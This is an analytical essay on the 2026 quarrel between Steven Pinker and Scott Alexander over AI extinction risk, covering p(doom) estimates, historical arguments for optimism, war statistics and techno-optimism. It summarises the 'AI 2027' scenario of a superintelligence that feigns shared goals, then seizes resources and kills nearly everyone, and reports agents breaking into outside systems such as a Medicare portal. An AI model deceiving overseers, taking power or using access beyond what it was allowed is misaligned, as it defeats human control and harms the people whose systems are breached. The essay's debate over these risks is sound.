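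Aaronson's predictions were at first no better than Pinker's. In a comment that appears in New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), he admitted that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had thought that researchers might need centuries to work out what to do with faster computers. Pinker also conceded in 2022 that GPT-3 and similar models had refuted his intuitions. Aaronson then expected further surprises and took a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, while Pinker continued to doubt that new models would overcome the faults of earlier ones.

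### The quarrel with Scott Alexander

In September 2026 the danger of human extinction from AI suddenly became a popular subject. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at over 10% (Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to "pace the frontier", or coordinate to slow AI progress. Pinker's social media posts had meanwhile angered Alexander, who on 20 September challenged him to a public debate.

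Pinker declined on 26 September. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He had taken part in only one, with Matt Ridley on his side. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity, but repeated that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the machine that turns people into paper clips. He also thought that bets should be about verifiable predictions rather than an audience's vote. (His own predictions about language models would have made poor bets.)

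The letter repeats the objection Pinker had made to Russell and Aaronson, that people who fear AI imagine intelligence as a single quantity that could rise until a machine knew everything. Alexander replied on 6 October that his argument doesn't require this assumption. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model will pass humans. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good reason to expect that to happen just below the human level.

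He also argues that a general factor of intelligence is not unique to humans. Psychologists have found that rats' abilities correlate much as human ones do, and other researchers have found similar patterns across species of primates and birds. Across generations of AI, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in these skills.

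The AI evidence matters more here than the animal evidence, but it doesn't show that different abilities share a mechanism. Newer models have more computing power and more data, so their abilities would rise together, as a child's height and vocabulary do, even if each depended on a separate mechanism. Pinker could therefore keep his comparison with car ratings. But Alexander only needs the abilities to keep improving together, whatever the reason. If the same investment improves nearly all of them at once, it makes little practical difference whether intelligence is one thing or many.

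Pinker answered at much greater length on 23 November. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with the grimmer ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In that ending, a superintelligent AI pretends to share human goals, cures most diseases and ends poverty. It covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that 2027, which the authors called the most likely year, was only six weeks away. This is a little unfair, since the killing comes three years later in the story and the authors' median dates were later still.

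*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards points to each man in Rand's voice, covers much of the rest of the quarrel. Pinker is reassured that AI depends on people for chips and electricity, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of both. This dependence is a real obstacle to a takeover today, but it will last only as long as people refuse to let machines run their own supplies. In "AI 2027", the machine gets its own factories before it attacks.

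They also disagree about whether machines can suffer. According to Robbins, Pinker calls concern for their suffering "depraved". Alexander points to a "pain vector", a pattern of activity inside a model that is associated with pain, and compares sceptics to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic. Robbins's Rand replies that the vector is only a record of words. The answer would affect how people ought to treat machines, but it has little bearing on the risk of extinction, because a program can pursue a goal without feeling anything, as chess programs presumably do.

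### "Moods with decimal points"

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to Pinker, Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. Amodei's figure is apparently 10–25%, according to Ronacher (2026) in *P(doom)*. Pinker dismisses such numbers as "moods with decimal points", in a phrase Robbins quotes, and Harford also mocks the habit of making up a number when a question involves too many considerations to keep in mind.

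Pinker had already attacked the reasoning behind these numbers in a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He complained that people worried about AI build long abstract arguments by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". In such an argument, two people who differ modestly about each step can differ tenfold about the chance of doom. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen. If each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, the total is about 3%.

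The same arithmetic makes it hard to be sure that the risk is negligible. If catastrophe requires five steps and each has a 50% chance, the overall chance is still about 3%, and there may be several routes to catastrophe. For the risk to be close to zero, Pinker needs every route to include at least one very unlikely step. He thinks he has such a step, because he sees no reason why a machine would want to harm people or why its designers would let it.

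Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes a survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or higher. Most were academics with no company affiliation, so the survey is good evidence against the theory that companies invented the fear to advertise their products. It gives little support to the 10% figure itself, because no researcher has a record of forecasting extinctions.

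Pinker is right that these estimates are much less reliable than they look. He jokes that Alexander thinks extinction is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. But unlike bets on the nomination, which will be settled, a bet on human extinction could never pay the winner. Still, Pinker can't avoid estimating the risk himself, because calling a scenario preposterous means giving it a very low probability without stating a number. And nobody needs to choose between 10% and 30% to decide that better safety testing is worth the money.

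### Able machines and dangerous ones

Pinker had two separate reasons for calm. He doubted that anyone would build a machine with broadly superhuman abilities, and he thought that such a machine would have no wish to dominate people. AI's progress counts against the first reason but does not refute the second. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a system can solve a very hard problem when someone gives it one, but not that the system would want to dominate people. Aaronson defends the idea of superintelligence without predicting disaster, and in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* he explains why he is "still not fully on board" with the best-known doom scenario.

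The second reason does become more important as machines become more capable, because a capable system with a badly chosen goal could do far more damage than a weak one. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a forum discussion of the 2022 exchange, complained that Pinker kept replying to a fear of machines that lust for power. Their worry, like Russell's, was about machines that seek power as a means to something else. That worry would remain even if intelligence and dominance were as distinct as Pinker says.

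Both sides can cite the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computer systems, including a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurer. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argues that the real danger is mundane and that AI companies make it worse by worrying about a "machine god". Pinker could agree, since a break-in is a familiar kind of failure with familiar remedies. But competent engineers released these agents. Ronacher, a software engineer, doubts that today's agents are close to copying themselves to survive, but he thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic can be unaware of what their systems are doing. That is hard to reconcile with Pinker's confidence that designers would test a powerful machine properly before releasing it. The break-ins are much stronger evidence of poor control than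 of a drive for power.

Developers have also shown some caution. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). No incident had prompted the delay. Pinker can take this as a sign that engineers behave sensibly without a catastrophe first. Alexander can answer that they acted because they took seriously the fears Pinker considers exaggerated. He can also say that the delay was too short to matter much. The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

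### The dangers Pinker accepts

Pinker has acknowledged that AI can cause harm. He told Aaronson in 2022 that systems built to replace workers may cause mass unemployment, that systems built to sort people may do so unfairly, and that people may use systems built to deceive for "nefarious" ends. He said these dangers "are not conjectural" and expected each to need its own mix of policies and technical fixes, as falls, fires and drownings do.

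The subtitle of Pinker's 2026 letter to Alexander granted that "the dangers of AI are real" but added that "doomerism may be counterproductive". His November essay separates AI safety, which he supports, from AI doom. According to Robbins, both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it rather than ban it. Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for the harm they cause, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. If alignment research failed, Alexander would also permanently ban minds smarter than humans.

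Liability works well for harms like the Medicare breach, where there is a company to sue and a victim to compensate. An accident that caused extinction would leave nobody to sue, so liability gives companies too little reason to prevent one. Pinker's safeguards are therefore enough only if he is right that such an accident is very unlikely.

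## Does past progress show that AI will turn out well?

People who think such an accident is unlikely usually point to history. People have feared new technologies for centuries, and most of those technologies made life better. For this reason, Schlott (2026) calls history "a helpful guide" to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary on the Cato Institute's website.

The record of past progress is good evidence that AI will bring large benefits but weak evidence about extinction, because people would see much the same record whether the risk of catastrophe had been zero or small.

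### The argument at its strongest

Ridley quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who asked in 1830 why people with "nothing but improvement behind us" should expect only decline ahead. A trend alone won't persuade anyone who thinks AI is different, but optimists can also explain why earlier forecasts of disaster failed. Forecasters tended to assume that people would carry on as before, but people changed what they did. Ehrlich expected metals to become scarcer, but producers found more and buyers found substitutes. If AI causes trouble, people will presumably respond too, by fixing faults, changing laws or refusing to buy it.

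Pinker takes a deeper version of this argument from David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Pinker credited Deutsch with a rational basis for expecting progress. Deutsch argues that people can solve any problem once they have the right knowledge, unless the solution would break the laws of nature. That is a better basis for optimism than a past trend, and Deutsch said he would bet on explanations over extrapolated trends. He gave the example of energy, where nobody in 1900 would have guessed that uranium could supply the next century's electricity. But people may not find the right knowledge in time, and Deutsch also holds that solutions create new problems.

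John Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) lists failed prophecies. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. They feared chemical weapons, which armies hardly used in the Second World War. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving towards nuclear war and that nobody could prevent it. Ten years later the Cold War was ending with very little bloodshed. Alarmists moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and Mueller thinks they now worry about AI simply because it is the only threat they have left.

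### War, averages and extremes

AI could raise average welfare for decades and then cause a catastrophe, so a rising average is not much reassurance. War statistics have the same problem. Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence has declined over the centuries.

Some kinds clearly have. Pinker and Tupy (2025), in *The Golden Age of Humanity?*, put homicide in fourteenth-century European countries at about 40 per 100,000 people a year, compared with about 1 today. A murderer rarely kills more than a few people, so no single crime could reverse that trend. Deaths in war are fat-tailed, which means that a few enormous wars account for most of the total. A common model is a power law, in which the chance that a war kills at least x people is

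(x ÷ m)^−α

Here m is the death toll of the smallest war in the data, and a lower α means that huge wars are less rare. If α is 0.5, one war in ten is at least 100 times as deadly as the smallest, and one in a hundred is at least 10,000 times as deadly. A century that happens to have no huge wars will look peaceful even if the risk of one has not changed.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb applied methods of this kind to more than 500 conflicts from the past two thousand years in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016). They estimated that α is below 1, which implies an infinite average death toll, so they adjusted the model because no war can kill more people than exist. The adjusted average was still considerably higher than the average for recorded wars, which suggests that the record understates how bad a war could be. They found no trend in the time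 between very large wars and concluded that the evidence does not support a decline in war.

The peace since 1945 is too short to show that very large wars have become less likely. For a rough estimate, suppose wars that kill at least ten million people break out at random, once a century on average. If that rate never changed, the chance of none in the 81 years since 1945 would be e^−0.81, or about 44%. It would take about 300 years without such a war to bring the chance down to 5%. In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset used a fuller model of wars between states and found that the post-war peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

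Pinker had answered an earlier version of Taleb's criticism in 2012, saying that his book discusses fat tails at length, covers much besides war, and describes the past without promising that the decline will continue. This is a fair defence of the book. Cirillo and Taleb also didn't show that the danger of war is unchanged, because the record is too short to establish or rule out a decline. But if Pinker's graphs describe only the past, nobody can use them to show that a new technology is safe. An optimist would need a reason why catastrophe has become less likely. Pinker offers such reasons for war, including trade, democracy and international organisations, but they don't apply to AI.

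### What survivors can learn

Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Suppose people have drawn 100 important technologies. If 3% of the balls were black, the chance of drawing none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the record would be decent evidence that black balls are rarer than 3%. If 1% were black, the chance would be 37%, so the record couldn't rule out a rate of 1%.

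The comparison also treats AI as one more invention, although earlier inventions did not make plans of their own. People adapted to new machines partly because people remained in charge. Horses were not in charge, and they fared worse when petrol engines replaced them. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from over 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960.

The record of past progress also has a survivorship problem, because nobody can observe a history in which humanity died out. If technology had carried a 0.1% chance of human extinction every year for 200 years, humanity would have survived in about 82% of such histories. At 1% a year, it would have survived in only about 13%. In both cases, everyone alive at the end would look back on two centuries in which humanity had not died out.

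History still provides some evidence about the risk of extinction. Survivorship bias hides extinctions, but people would still be here to record a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, and no technology has yet caused one. If inventions often came close to ending the species, people would probably have seen some disasters of that size. Near misses, however, are evidence of greater danger. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

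Optimists can also reply that survivorship doesn't excuse bad forecasting. Morgenthau was certain of nuclear war, and he was wrong. If people who fear AI reason as he did, his failure should count against them. How much it should count depends on what they predict. Someone who makes five independent forecasts of disaster at 10% each has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing none come true. With thirty such forecasts the chance is about 4%, so if none came true, it would be fair to conclude that the forecaster's probabilities were too high. Mueller complains that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who gave AI a 10% chance of ending it will say that they were 90% right. This is a fair complaint and a good reason to ask them for forecasts about smaller and nearer events.

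Some warnings don't come true because people act on them. In the 1970s chemists warned that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, and the layer is recovering. Mueller approves of a newspaper editorial that said society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". But society is unlikely to decide this unless somebody first warns of the danger.

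False alarms have downsides. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) argues that a small number of people working on alignment could hardly be a serious problem. This argument is right about research, but it is a weaker defence of proposals to slow the whole industry, which could delay medical treatments and other benefits.

### The optimists disagree about danger

Ridley is optimistic about AI, but his main argument comes from ecology, according to *Ridley*, the Rational Optimist Society's account of a talk he gave in London. He said people should call AI "them" instead of "it". He expects many species of AI, each held in check by its rivals. Viruses and great white sharks also threaten people, he said, but none of them takes over the world, because each has to compete with everything else. In *New Podcast*, McBride summarizes Ridley's thesis as "Use an AI to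 catch an AI."

This is a reasonable objection to stories in which a single machine has no rivals, but it is less reassuring about people's place in the ecosystem. Competition among predators doesn't protect any particular prey, and most species that ever lived are extinct. Humans have also come to dominate the other species. AIs with different faults could usefully police one another, but companies train AIs in similar ways on similar data, so they may well share the same faults.

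In a 2010 review of *The Rational Optimist* for the *Wall Street Journal*, Bill Gates praised Ridley's account of exchange but thought the book neglected some serious threats. He wrote that some people would include superintelligent computers among these threats, and that he would include bioterrorism and pandemics. He noted that Ridley had briefly dismissed pandemics by pointing to the false alarm over swine flu the year before.

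Covid came ten years later, and the World Health Organization estimates that it had led to about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. A recent false alarm had been a poor guide to the next outbreak. Scientists produced vaccines within a year, so Covid did not refute Ridley's long-run optimism. But Ridley later co-wrote *Viral* (2021), which takes seriously the possibility that the virus escaped from a laboratory, in which case a single research accident killed millions of people.

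Rosling was more willing to list dangers. In *Factfulness* he named the five global risks that worried him most: a pandemic, a financial collapse, a world war, climate change and extreme poverty. AI was not among them, but he died before the first GPT model, so its omission is weak evidence of what he would think now. He defined a "possibilist" as someone who "neither hopes without reason, nor fears without reason". He also distrusted fear as a way to get people to act. When Al Gore wanted him to show audiences a worst-case climate projection, Rosling refused unless he could also show the probable and best cases. The same rule would suit forecasts about AI, which are often either utopian or apocalyptic.

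Max Roser, whose charts Pinker and Gates have used, is much more worried about AI than Pinker is. In a 2022 essay for Our World in Data, he argued that very powerful AI might arrive within decades and change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did. He treated both misuse and loss of control as serious risks, and wanted the wider public to take part in decisions about them. Roser shares much of Pinker's evidence about the past, so people can accept that evidence without sharing Pinker's view of AI.

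Tupy is best known for his work on resources and population, but the site he edits has published harsher criticism of people who fear AI. An essay in its newsletter, *Doomslayer June 2026* (2026), compares them to the horror writer H.P. Lovecraft, whose monster the Shoggoth has become a joke image for the alien thing behind a chatbot's friendly manner. According to the essay, Lovecraft and AI critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky both fear what the growth of knowledge will bring. This may describe a mood fairly, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's arguments, and Tupy doesn't necessarily agree with the essay just because he edits the site.

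### Andreessen's patron saints

Techno-optimism is the view that technological growth is the main source of human welfare and that people should speed it up, or at least not hold it back. Its best-known statement is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He believes in "accelerationism", which means deliberately speeding up technological development, and argues that slowing AI will cause deaths that it could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". He also describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology, under names including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

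The manifesto opens with three quotations, including one from Tupy on how suddenly living standards rose from the eighteenth century. At the end Andreessen names 56 "patron saints" of techno-optimism, including Ridley, Tupy, Julian Simon and Johan Norberg, a Swedish writer on progress, but not Pinker, Rosling or Roser. These are people Andreessen admires, and they do not necessarily share his views. The list also includes Bertrand Russell, who campaigned against nuclear weapons as a threat to human survival, and John von Neumann, who in 1955 published an essay called *Can We Survive Technology?*

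Tupy's economics is nevertheless close to Andreessen's. Both measure abundance by falling prices, although Tupy measures prices in hours of work. Both also follow Simon in treating people as the ultimate resource, and Andreessen thinks the population could easily grow to 50 billion. Ridley's idea that exchange lets ideas combine is much like Andreessen's "techno-capital machine", in which the best ideas win and combine to produce better ones. Pinker has less in common with Andreessen, though both regret that fear held back nuclear power.

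The main institutional link between these writers is the Cato Institute, which runs HumanProgress.org, published *Superabundance* and has Tupy as a senior fellow. Cato's libertarian outlook gives readers a reason to check which policies its writers credit for progress, but it doesn't make the price data wrong.

Tupy also disagrees with Andreessen on some important points. In their joint essay, Pinker and Tupy attack the Dark Enlightenment, a movement that rejects liberal democracy and is named after an essay by Nick Land. Land is another of Andreessen's patron saints and the source of the phrase "techno-capital machine". Pinker and Tupy also praise the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goal of ending extreme poverty within a decade. (They call it a Millennium Development Goal, but those expired in 2015.) Andreessen lists "Sustainable Development Goals" among the names of what he calls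 a demoralization campaign.

Progress studies is a separate but overlapping movement. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, proposed it in 2019 as a field that would study the causes of progress and how to speed it up. Cowen is fairly close to Pinker on AI. In 2023 Pinker complained that talk of AI doom ignores the history of technology. Cowen posted the complaint on the blog Marginal Revolution, where he called it harsh but said his own view was "not far from his". Others in the movement are more critical of their own side. Jason Crawford, who founded The Roots of Progress, describes one camp in the AI debate as pessimistic to the point of fatalism and the other as optimistic to the point of complacency. He thinks the optimists often dismiss the risks and play down the need for safety.

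Pinker supports regulation and legal liability, and is not an accelerationist. He sees risk management as part of engineering, whereas Andreessen sees it as part of a campaign against technology. In the conversation that Walker published, Pinker said that every AI researcher should be a safety researcher, because a useful machine has to avoid harming the people it serves. He also thought it was best to build AIs as tools "rather than as agents or rivals", advice that AI companies have since ignored.

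Pinker expects many of AI's harms to become apparent only once engineers have built particular systems, but an accident with such a system could be too large to learn from. Walker asked whether the danger lay with the most reckless developers, who might cut corners to win a race. Pinker replied that sophisticated systems take large organisations to build, and that these face the same ordinary constraints as any company. He was less confident that defenders would outwit somebody using AI to engineer a "supervirus", saying, "I think we don't know the answer."
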